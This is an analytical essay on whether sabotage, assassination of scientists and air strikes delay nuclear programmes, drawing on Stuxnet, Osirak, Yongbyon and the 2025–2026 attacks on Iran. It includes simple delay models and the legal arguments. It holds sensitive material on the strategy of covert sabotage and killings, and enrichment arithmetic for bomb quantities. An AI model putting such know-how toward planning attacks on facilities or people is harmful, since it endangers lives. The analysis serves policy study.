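Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University compared the costs on both sides. In the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), she estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran and set the programme back by less than three months. Breaking into computers is fairly cheap. The expensive part was learning how Iran ran its centrifuges, because engineers often carry that sort of knowledge in their heads and spies have to get it from people. (Sabotage of an AI training run might avoid some of this expense, since the process itself runs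 on computers.)

Slayton's comparison doesn't show that the operation was poor value for money. As she points out, both sides valued the fate of Iran's programme at far more than they spent. Even an expensive three-month delay could be worthwhile if it prevented a war.

### Measuring the delay

Much of the disagreement over whether sabotage worked disappears when output is compared with its earlier trend. Suppose a plant makes 60 kg of enriched uranium a month and has been raising that by 2 kg every month. Sabotage stops the growth for six months, and then it resumes at the old pace. A year after the attack the plant makes 72 kg a month, when on the old trend it would have made 84 kg. It has produced 762 kg over the year instead of 876 kg, and needs about another month and a half to make up the difference. An observer who looked only at the rise from 60 to 72 kg a month, an increase of a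 fifth, could conclude that the sabotage had failed. Counting the broken centrifuges would not measure the lost production either, because some may have been spares or due for replacement.

Stuxnet's effect at Natanz is hard to measure because the earlier trend is unclear. In the damaged module, the number of cascades enriching uranium had already fallen from 12 in June 2009 to six in November. If Stuxnet caused that fall, the comparison should start before June, but the cause may have been poor manufacturing, which would mean the plant was in trouble even without sabotage. The amount of enriched uranium produced from each kilogram fed in doesn't reveal lasting harm either. The Institute for Science and International Security (2011) found that it rose after the attack and was back to about its summer 2009 level by the autumn of 2011.

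Enrichment figures also don't measure everything the attackers wanted. Obama reportedly feared that if Olympic Games failed, Israel would attack before sanctions and diplomacy had time to work. Israel did not bomb Natanz until 2025, but no one can say how much of that restraint was due to the computer worm.

Vićić and colleagues think Stuxnet's most important effect was on Iran's confidence. In their model, a government abandons a weapon if the cost of sanctions, S, exceeds the weapon's value, V, multiplied by the chance of building it. Hidden sabotage makes that chance look smaller than it is, by a factor of 1 + γ. If the target thinks there is a probability p that its opponent is incapable of such sabotage, a sabotaged programme will be abandoned when its true chance of success is below

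S / [V × (p / (1 + γ) + 1 − p)]

Suppose sanctions impose a loss equal to 40% of the weapon's value and sabotage halves the apparent chance of success, so γ is 1. A target that is 90% sure its opponent can't sabotage the programme will give up even if its true chance of success is as high as 72%. A target that is only 10% sure will give up only if its true chance is below about 42%, close to the 40% threshold that would apply if sabotage were impossible.

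The theory fits Iran's growing willingness to negotiate around 2010 and the 2015 nuclear deal. But sanctions were also tightening in those years, and Barzashka thinks the worm made a diplomatic solution harder. The timing is too weak as evidence to decide between these explanations.

### Killing scientists

Attackers killed 10 scientists in Iran's nuclear programme between 2007 and the Israeli attacks of June 2025, according to the political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark in Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*. They have collected nearly 100 cases since 1944 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep an adversary from getting weapons of mass destruction.

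Most of the attacks in Iran used simple means such as gunmen and car bombs. In January 2012 a motorcyclist fixed a bomb to the car of Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan. According to Zero Day's *Going Nuclear*, an Iranian official said afterwards that Roshan had managed Natanz and bought special equipment for the programme. In November 2020 a remotely operated machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, widely regarded as the architect of Iran's nuclear programme. Many people blame Israel. Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani survived a car bomb in 2010 and went on to lead Iran's Atomic Energy Organization.

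Nobody has shown publicly how much these killings delayed Iran's programme. According to the Cato Institute, Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013, and several of the killings took place in that period. This is good evidence that the killings did not stop enrichment, which thousands of people knew how to run. It is much weaker evidence about their effect on weapon design, where a few specialists may matter more and inspectors publish no monthly figures.

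The harms are easier to see. Days after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20% and threatening to restrict inspections, though anger over American sanctions was also a cause. Tobey (2012) warned in *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets* that killings could provoke retaliation, spoil negotiations and make inspectors' work harder, in return for a modest delay. Siegfried Hecker and Abbas Milani argued in a 2015 paper, quoted by The National (2025), that such killings also damaged the scientific cooperation needed to reduce nuclear dangers.

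The main legal objection is that most of these scientists were civilians, killed in peacetime on their own country's territory. Even in war, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and it is hard to argue that research on a bomb that may never exist qualifies. Physics World published a broader objection, that tolerating the killing of Iranian researchers for their expertise will make it harder to protect Chinese, European or American ones.

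Defenders reply that a nuclear attack could kill hundreds of thousands of people, and that a few targeted deaths are better than an air war. This argument depends on the killings preventing an attack or a war, and nobody has shown that they do. Tobey's own answer is that a government that believes its survival is at stake will probably set law and ethics aside, which is more a prediction than a justification.

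Stuxnet raises a milder version of the problem. An analysis published by the Carnegie Endowment treats it as preventive force because it did physical damage, and the UN Charter generally forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Stuxnet's defenders can point out that it spared lives and that Iran was enriching uranium in defiance of Security Council resolutions, but those resolutions did not authorise an attack on the plant.

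### How sabotage goes wrong

Stuxnet spread far beyond Natanz, and a security company in Belarus found it in the summer of 2010. After that, Iranian officials could blame failures on sabotage instead of their own engineers. They quickly suspected sabotage after a fire at Natanz in 2020 and a blackout there in 2021. In the model of Vićić and colleagues, sabotage no longer discourages the target once it is exposed, but stopping it would encourage the target, because a target that expects sabotage assumes its real prospects are better than its test results suggest.

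**Repair.** Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges within months, and Albright and Stricker, in *Iran's Nuclear Program in 2011*, judged that it had largely recovered. It had also changed suppliers several times for the devices that control centrifuge speed. A foreign intelligence service had reportedly sabotaged some that it bought in Turkey. Repairs can leave a programme stronger. After the 2021 blackout, Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, promised to fill Natanz with advanced machines that could enrich several times as much uranium.

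Unlike a bomb, a computer worm leaves its victims a working copy. Albright and colleagues worried in 2010 that a hostile state might adapt Stuxnet to attack American power grids. Slayton's findings suggest this is harder than it sounds, because the code is of limited use without detailed knowledge of the new target. Copying the use of cyberattacks as a political tool was easier. Iran invested heavily in its own hacking forces and by 2012 was using software that wiped its victims' computers.

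Defenders learn from each attack where to put guards, backups and checks. An attack may also persuade a government to move work from declared plants to secret ones. The Strategist's *What caused the explosion at a nuclear facility in central Iran?* reported this concern in 2020. Outsiders would then lose the inspection data they had used to judge whether the sabotage was working.

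## Deciding whether to bomb a weapons programme

Aircraft can destroy a plant in minutes, while saboteurs could only slow it down, but a bombing is much harder to hide and more likely to start a war. A preventive strike targets something that may become a threat later, such as an unfinished reactor. A pre-emptive strike targets an enemy who is about to attack, for example by hitting missiles that crews are fuelling for launch. Nearly all strikes that governments consider against weapons programmes are preventive.

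A government considering a strike has to ask whether it can locate and reach the vital parts of the programme, how long the target would need to rebuild, whether the attack would make the target more determined, what retaliation would follow, and whether the strike is lawful. It makes sense to take the questions in that order, because the other answers hardly matter if the target is the wrong building, as al-Shifa probably was.

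### Finding and reaching the vital parts

The ideal target is a single plant that the programme can't do without. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one, as Fuhrmann points out in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had many sites, including some the Americans didn't know about, and many of the bombs aimed at the known sites missed.

In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq again, in Operation Desert Fox, with the stated aim of degrading its WMD capabilities. According to Fuhrmann, only one target, a plant with machine tools for developing centrifuges, seems to have mattered to the nuclear programme. There was little else to hit, because Iraq had dismantled its WMD programmes after the 1991 war. UN weapons inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return until November 2002. Foreign governments therefore lacked their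 best source of information on Iraq in the years before the mistaken American estimate of 2002.

Some targets are too small to find. *North Korea's Nuclear 'Threat'*, in The Wilson Quarterly, summarises the analyst Michael Mazarr's argument that the plutonium North Korea had allegedly taken from its reactor by the early 1990s would fit inside a football. The country had also dug shelters deep into hard rock. Bombers could have destroyed the reactor and still left North Korea with the plutonium.

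### The raid on Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to supply Iraq with a large research reactor and a smaller one, together known as Osirak. Iraq had wanted a different type, which would have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year, but France did not supply it. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Iranian aircraft slightly damaged the site in September 1980. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the large reactor before it started operating, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

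After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, its prime minister, Menachem Begin, said Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced "three, four, five bombs". Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and many people credited the raid. Ehud Barak, a later Israeli prime minister, estimated that it had delayed Iraq's programme by up to 15 years. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the Gulf War, thanked the pilots for making his job easier.

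The political scientist Dan Reiter disputed this in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). He began with the reactor, which was a poor source of plutonium. The estimates he collected of its plutonium output differ widely. The last column of this table shows how long the reactor would have taken to produce 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity, under each estimate.

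| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraq, 1979 | About 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | About 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | About 8 kg | 1 year |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid | 25 kg | 4 months |

The CIA thought that a blanket of uranium around the reactor core could raise plutonium output to 10 kg a year, but that Iraq would struggle to build one without the French or the IAEA noticing. French technicians worked at the reactor all the time. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, the Iraqis would have had to move highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. They would also have used more fuel than normal research required, and France could have stopped supplying it.

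Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, objected that Iraq could keep inspectors out, as it had for a few months after the Iranian raid. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed during that period and that the IAEA afterwards accounted for all the fuel. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) reports that American documents released that year also suggest the reactor's European builders had already contained the danger. Reiter's case is weaker for the years after 1989, because Iraq had agreed to admit the French technicians only until then.

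Richard Betts, a specialist in military strategy, made a further objection in *The Osirak fallacy* (2006). He called the destruction of the reactor "practically superfluous" because Iraq would have needed a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium on a significant scale and had made no move to build one. That is a slight overstatement, because Italy had supplied Iraq with "hot cells", shielded rooms in which technicians could have extracted some plutonium. Reiter doubts, though, that they could have done so without foreigners noticing.

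### What Iraq did next

In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading nuclear physicist he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him Iraq needed something to deter Israel. By Reiter's figures, the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

The programme also became harder to detect. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was gone while Iraq worked on enriching uranium elsewhere. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their plants, and to build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the structure fit for quick repair.

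Using material that became available only after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concluded that the raid "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". Before the raid, Iraq's nuclear work was basically drifting, according to a summary of the article in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. The Iraqis had wanted Osirak for the know-how, which they could have used if they later acquired a better reactor outside IAEA safeguards.

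Reiter, by contrast, writes that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb. Reiter's source is a memoir by Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom Saddam's son-in-law called a "professional liar". If Hamza is right, the raid enlarged an existing weapons programme; otherwise, it may have created one. Neither version fits the claim that Israel ended Iraq's nuclear ambitions in 1981.

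Tamsett makes the best argument for the raid. He says it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which Iraq never produced enough of. Braut-Hegghammer partly agrees, since she found the new route was harder and took longer. In August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, and Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. Betts thought Iraq was much closer, and might have had a weapon if Saddam had waited another year before invading Kuwait.

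Tamsett's argument works only if Osirak would have given Iraq a bomb sooner, which is unlikely, at least before 1989, because the reactor was supervised. There is better evidence that the raid strengthened Saddam's commitment to getting a bomb, though the war with Iran, which began in September 1980, had already given him a reason to want one. Israel probably gained little time, and the raid led Iraq to replace a reactor under foreign supervision with a programme that foreigners couldn't watch.

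### Sixteen attacks

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a government attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found statistically that governments were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had previously been in violent conflict with the other country, if that country was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation didn't seem to hold governments back.

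In their second study, published in 2011, they examined whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, in peace and in war, had worked. They found that peacetime attacks delayed the target's nuclear programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because many missed their targets or the attacker didn't know where the important plants were.

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, which summarises both studies, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) explain that some attacks succeeded because the targets had concentrated their work in one place and depended on foreign suppliers, who sometimes refused to help again. France, for example, never rebuilt Osirak.

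The two authors counted only two peacetime strikes, Israel's attacks on Iraq's Osirak reactor and on Syria, so their finding about peacetime depends heavily on Osirak, the case scholars dispute most. Israel and the United States both bombed Iran in 2025. The authors had thought an attack on Iran less likely than the news coverage suggested, partly because neither country had fought an open war with it.

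In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief from October 2011, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the result of bombing depends on how advanced the programme is. She reasons that a country just starting out may find rebuilding too expensive and have trouble finding suppliers. A country that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and its officials have more invested in continuing. She presents this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to test it properly.

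### A simple model of delay

A rough calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows how an attack can destroy a plant and still bring the bomb closer. Suppose a programme needs another T months to produce a weapon. An attack costs it D months, the direct setback, and after that the government works s times as fast as before, because it has added money and staff. Without the attack it would finish in T months. With the attack it finishes in D + T/s months. The difference is

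net delay = D − T(1 − 1/s)

If an attack directly sets a programme back 12 months but the remaining work then goes 1.5 times as fast, a programme that was 60 months from a bomb gets there 8 months sooner than it would have without the attack. One that was 12 months away gets there 8 months later.

| Time still needed | Speed-up of 1.2 | Speed-up of 1.5 | Speed-up of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 months' delay | 8 months' delay | 6 months' delay |
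| 36 months | 6 months' delay | No change | 6 months sooner |
| 60 months | 2 months' delay | 8 months sooner | 18 months sooner |

The direct setback from an attack is usually smaller when the target has almost finished. This weakens the case for waiting that the table seems to make, which is that the target then has less remaining work to speed up. Early on, the target may depend on one imported reactor that nobody will replace. If losing it causes a direct setback of 36 months, the 60-month programme finishes 16 months late even with a speed-up of 1.5. An advanced country with spare equipment might repair the damage in two months. If it was a year from a bomb and then works 1.5 times as fast, it finishes two months sooner than it would have without the attack.

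The model also assumes that the target responds by working harder. If the attack instead discourages the government and it works at half its old speed, s is 0.5 and the 60-month programme is delayed by 72 months. A new regime might abandon the work altogether. The formula also can't describe a country that had no plan to build a bomb until somebody attacked it, which was Iraq's position in 1981 according to Braut-Hegghammer.

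Repeated strikes are another omission. During the Second World War the Allies kept attacking a plant in Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. A commando raid failed in 1942, and bombing in November 1943 set production back by a few months. When the Germans tried to ship heavy water and equipment out of Norway in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry. A paper published by the Washington Institute, a think tank, argues that a preventive attack on Iran should prepare the way for diplomacy to stop Iran rebuilding its programme, or for further strikes if it did rebuild.

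Braut-Hegghammer doubts that repeated strikes are a lasting solution. The Allies were already at war with Germany, so another raid had few further political consequences. In peacetime, each new strike risks starting a war, and the attacker must first find the rebuilt plants.

### Yongbyon and the risk of war

In 1994 North Korea shut down its reactor at Yongbyon and began removing the used fuel, which contained enough plutonium for five or six bombs, according to Sigal's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*. William Perry, the American defence secretary, had a plan to destroy the site with cruise missiles and stealth aircraft. He believed the Pentagon could do it without spreading radiation, but he expected North Korea to attack the South in return, as he explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn't go to war* (2017). General Gary Luck, who commanded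 American forces in Korea, warned that if the United States bombed the site as Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, the North Koreans "will be coming south".

Perry and Ashton Carter, then one of his assistant secretaries, also prepared to mobilise hundreds of thousands of American troops for the war that would probably have followed, as Dawn reported in *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea*. In remarks quoted by the Cato Institute, they said they had expected the war to kill thousands of American soldiers and tens of thousands of South Korean soldiers. The Washington Examiner's *The time a US president considered bombing a nuclear facility* gives a Pentagon estimate of up to a million casualties. That figure is much larger partly because it includes civilians and losses on both sides.

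Former president Jimmy Carter then announced on CNN that he had the outline of a deal with North Korea. This made it very hard for President Clinton to order an attack, and he accepted the deal, which led to the Agreed Framework. The Framework froze plutonium work for eight years, which probably gained more time than bombing would have, since North Korea had built its reactor itself and could have built another.

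The Yongbyon case can be reconciled with Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that fear of retaliation doesn't deter attacks. Their data count serious consideration as well as actual attacks, so a government can appear in them for drawing up a plan that it later drops out of fear. A statistical result across many cases is also weak evidence about a country whose artillery can reach its neighbour's capital.

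### Preventive force and the law

Without the Security Council's approval, a state may use force only in self-defence. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs". *A more secure world* (United Nations, 2004), a report by a panel of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General, accepts that a pre-emptive strike is lawful if an attack is imminent, nothing else would stop it, and the strike is proportionate.

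The U.N. High-Level Panel held that preventive strikes, which target threats that are not yet imminent, are not lawful unless the Security Council approves them. It reasoned that there is time to put the evidence to the Council and, if the Council refuses, to try negotiation, deterrence or containment. It also feared the precedent: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." Kirgis (2004), in *International Law and the Report of the High-Level U.N. Panel*, took this as a clear rejection of the Bush administration's 2002 claim that the United States could act against emerging threats "before they are fully formed".

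A critic published by the Hoover Institution replied that no responsible leader who knew of a planned nuclear attack would wait until it was imminent. The critic argued that a threat's gravity and probability should count for more than its timing. This argument is strong when a government knows of a plan to attack, but much weaker when the target is an unfinished reactor, because the government has to guess whether the reactor's owner will build a bomb and then whether he would use it. The panel's own answer also has a practical weakness, because any of the five permanent members can veto a Security Council decision.

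All 15 members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted to condemn the Osirak raid, which its defenders argued was pre-emptive and therefore legal. In *Resolution 487* (1981), the Council called the raid a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. It noted that Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that the IAEA had found its safeguards there satisfactory, while Israel had never joined the treaty. The Council said Iraq was entitled to compensation and asked Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection.

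The resolution imposed no sanctions. President Reagan had approved a strategy of condemning Israel harshly while limiting its punishment, according to the Wilson Center's *Osirak Air Raid*. A government with a powerful ally on the Council may therefore expect little punishment for an unlawful strike. But India dropped a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because its officials feared condemnation, and George W. Bush turned down Israel's request to bomb Al Kibar because he expected "severe blowback".

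The military case for striking early is also hard to reconcile with the law on self-defence. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the attacks that delayed a programme came well before the target was close to a bomb, when an attacker has the weakest claim to self-defence. By the time the target is about to attack, it may already have a nuclear weapon with which to retaliate.

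## The attacks on Iran's nuclear programme in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Iran was a much harder target than Iraq in 1981 or Syria in 2007. Iraq and Syria had each had one unfinished reactor. Iran had three working enrichment plants, engineers who knew how to build more, and a stock of highly enriched uranium small enough to move by truck. Israel and the United States have since attacked Iran in two wars, which are the largest recent test of whether force can stop a nuclear programme.

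### Two wars and a referral

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-member board of governors found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. It was the first such finding against Iran in nearly two decades, as Alvira notes in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (2026). The board objected mainly to Iran's failure since 2019 to explain nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to let inspectors see it. Israel started bombing Iran on 13 June, and the inspectors cancelled their visit.

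The Israeli campaign lasted until 24 June. On 22 June American bombers dropped 14 of their heaviest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA.

Britain, France and Germany then used the "snapback" procedure, which the Security Council had created when it endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal. It let a party to the deal restore the earlier UN sanctions without Russia or China being able to veto them. By the Western account, six resolutions came back into force on 28 September 2025, and they included a demand that Iran stop all enrichment. Iran had agreed new inspection procedures with the IAEA in Cairo earlier that month, but cancelled them on 20 November, when the IAEA's board passed another resolution criticising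 Iran.

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, attended both rounds, and technical talks were due in Vienna the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) lists the targets as Revolutionary Guard command posts, air defences, missile and drone sites, and military airfields. The attackers also hit some nuclear sites, but these were a smaller part of this campaign than of the first.

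The two sides reached a ceasefire on 8 April and signed a memorandum on 18 June. The Associated Press's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that the draft required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States to waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The memorandum left a final nuclear agreement to 60 days of talks. Three weeks after the signing, President Trump declared the ceasefire "over" and American forces resumed bombing. Knox reports in *US strikes target Iran's ability to control Strait of Hormuz* (2026) that this time they aimed at Iran's coast. The 17 August deadline passed without a final agreement, and on 9 September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council.

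### Damage to the plants

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Grossi told the board that the June 2025 attacks had affected seven facilities containing nuclear material, as well as an unfinished reactor at Khondab, and had left 13 others untouched. The last is the new Isfahan enrichment plant, which Iran says the attackers also struck. The agency can't check this because Iran has never told it exactly where the plant is.

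| Site | What outsiders know | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Both enrichment plants destroyed or badly damaged in 2025; entrance buildings damaged in March 2026 | The purpose of later activity there |
| Fordow | Enrichment plant inside a mountain destroyed or badly damaged | The purpose of later activity there |
| Isfahan processing plants | Buildings for converting uranium and making uranium metal destroyed | What happened to the material inside |
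| Isfahan tunnels | Held uranium enriched to 20% and 60% before the attacks | Whether the uranium is still there |
| Isfahan enrichment plant | Declared on 12 June 2025 | Exact location, contents and condition |
| Khondab | Reactor damaged in 2025; heavy-water plant severely damaged in March 2026 | The reactor's present condition |

The loss of production capacity was very large. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges at the known sites, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The institute saw "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants. Tariq Rauf, a nuclear verification specialist, also lists the processing buildings and a centrifuge factory among the losses in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025).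 A country that replaces an enrichment hall also needs a plant to make the gas that goes into it, unless it already has enough gas.

Most of the evidence comes from satellite images, which show a collapsed roof much more clearly than the inside of a mountain. The IAEA's February 2026 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, describes activity at Natanz and Fordow but does not explain it. Workers could be clearing rubble, recovering equipment or rebuilding.

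### The missing uranium

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the first attacks began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it and calculated the rest from operating records. They have not seen any of the uranium since.

The agency's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235. In uranium enriched to 60%, that amount is contained in

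25 / 0.60 ≈ 42 kg

of material, so the whole stock comes to

440.9 / 42 ≈ 10.5

significant quantities. This is why Grossi told the Associated Press that Iran could make as many as 10 bombs, while adding that it did not have one. The figure is approximate. Further enrichment to 90% leaves some uranium-235 in the waste, and if that waste is still 20% uranium-235, the stock is enough for about nine bombs. A skilled designer, on the other hand, might need less than 25 kg for each.

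Before the war Iran kept uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in the Isfahan tunnels. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed vehicles regularly visiting the tunnel entrance, and asked to inspect. Iran replied that attackers had struck the tunnels, but did not say what had happened to the uranium. It could still be there, or Iran could have moved some or all of it. As a solid, the 60% stock would take up only about an eighth of a cubic metre, not counting its containers. In November 2026 Grossi said the agency didn't know where the uranium was, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026).

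The missing enrichment plant makes this more serious. In its *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, the Institute for Science and International Security judges that Iran intended to put the plant inside the same mountain at Isfahan. If so, the uranium and a partly equipped enrichment hall may be close together. But the tunnels were heavily damaged, and Iran may never have installed any centrifuges. The IAEA doesn't know, and by November 2026 it was "increasingly concerned", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

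### Estimates of the delay

American officials disagreed widely about how far the first campaign had set back Iran's programme. A preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked within days of the strikes, put the setback at a few months. Trump insisted that the sites were "obliterated". John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and on 2 July the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, put the delay at one to two years. Grossi thought Iran could have a few centrifuge cascades running again within months.

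| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency | A few months | Overall setback, judged within days and with little evidence |
| CIA director | Years | Time to rebuild several destroyed facilities |
| Pentagon | One to two years | Overall setback; method unpublished |
| Grossi | Months | Time to restart some enrichment |
| Institute for Science and International Security | Nearly 22,000 centrifuges lost | Capacity at the known plants, with no date for recovery |

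Several of these estimates can be right at once, because Iran might take years to rebuild Natanz but only months to start a few cascades somewhere else. Which estimate matters depends on what Iran wants, since fuelling power stations requires large plants like those it lost, while making a first bomb requires far less capacity.

By the formula given earlier for enrichment effort, a country starting with uranium enriched to 4% needs about 1,380 separative work units to make enough 90% uranium for one bomb. Starting from 60%, and leaving waste at 20%, it needs about 62. If Iran had 150 advanced centrifuges in a hidden hall, less than 1% of the number of machines it lost, and each did five units a year, they could do those 62 units in a month. Inspectors have had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so they don't know whether it has 150 spare machines or several thousand.

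This doesn't mean that Iran is a month from a bomb. It would have to recover the uranium, get a secret enrichment hall working and avoid discovery. It would then have to turn the uranium gas into metal, and the attackers destroyed the plant at Isfahan built to do that. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists in June 2025. The longest delay may therefore be in making the weapon, the stage for which there is the least public evidence.

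A year and a half later, the time given in the shortest estimates has passed. Nobody has shown publicly that Iran is enriching again, but the IAEA can't confirm that it has stopped. If Iran has not restarted, the shorter estimates could still be right, because they described what Iran could do if it chose to. None of these estimates accounts for the second war, which did further damage and may have changed Iran's intentions.

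### The legal dispute

Whether the attacks were lawful is a separate question from whether Iran must still admit inspectors. The United States told the Security Council that its June 2025 strikes were collective self-defence, meaning the defence of an ally, in this case Israel. That claim is hard to reconcile with the UN Charter's limits on preventive force. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, had told Congress that the intelligence agencies judged Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Iran calls the attacks illegal and can cite the IAEA's General Conference, which has declared armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of international law. Grossi reminded the IAEA's board of this on the day the bombing began.

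Iran also argues that continuing threats have made ordinary inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". According to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said at the November 2026 board meeting that blaming Iran for the lack of inspections reversed cause and effect. Grossi answered in a letter of 3 February 2026 that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of threats.

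Iran's argument explains a temporary interruption of inspections well, since inspectors can't work under bombardment and the IAEA itself withdrew them in June 2025. It is a weaker reason for withholding information, because Iran could have told the agency what happened to its uranium without letting anyone into its tunnels. An unlawful attack would not by itself cancel Iran's safeguards agreement. Iran's breaches of that agreement would also not be enough to make an attack lawful.

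Russia and China side with Iran, which calls the restored sanctions "null and void". They argue that the European governments had no right to use snapback because those governments had broken their own commitments under the 2015 deal and skipped its dispute procedure. In their view, the Security Council resolution behind the deal expired on 18 October 2025, ending the remaining restrictions. The Western governments reply that Iran had broken the deal and that they followed the Council's procedure. In September 2025 Russia and China twice failed to win enough votes in the Council to keep the sanctions from returning.

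The same split limits the effect of the 2026 referral. The IAEA's statute requires the board to report non-compliance to the Security Council. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany said the board had postponed this "mandatory action" for more than a year to give Iran time. Russia and China had voted against the original finding of non-compliance, and either can veto a new Council resolution. On the Western account, the main UN sanctions were already back in force, so the referral did more to create a formal record than to add pressure.

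### The case for the attacks and the cost to inspections

Supporters of the attacks can point out that by June 2025 Iran was the only NPT member without nuclear weapons to have made uranium enriched to 60%, and that it had accumulated enough for about ten bombs. Several rounds of talks with the Trump administration that spring had not stopped the enrichment. Twelve days of bombing then removed more enrichment capacity than two decades of sabotage, including Stuxnet, had.

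The argument that diplomacy had failed applies much better to the years after 2018 than to the whole period. The 2015 deal had limited Iran to 300 kg of low-enriched uranium and about 5,000 working centrifuges, and inspectors could check that it complied. Iran started making 60% uranium in 2021, after the United States had left the deal and an attack had blacked out Natanz. Military force removed a capacity that the deal had earlier restrained, although some of the deal's limits would have expired in the years after 2025.

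The clearest harm from the attacks is the loss of inspections. Inspections were already weaker than under the deal, because Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. But before the attacks, inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and were supposed to verify highly enriched uranium every month.

Inspectors regained some access after the 2025 attacks. By late February 2026 they had visited every undamaged facility except an unfinished power station that held no nuclear material, but Iran still kept them away from the bombed sites. The 2026 attacks, which began two days after negotiators had met, ended this slow recovery. Afterwards, inspectors returned only to the Bushehr power station. Murphy reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) that it was also the only place they inspected in the quarter before the November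 board meeting.

Inspections are also harder to restore now because an inspector's report can help an enemy choose targets. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran wrote to the IAEA to warn that information from inspections could be misused. A government that expects to be bombed again has a reason to hide its uranium, whether or not it wants a weapon, though Western governments dismiss much of Iran's stated concern as an excuse.

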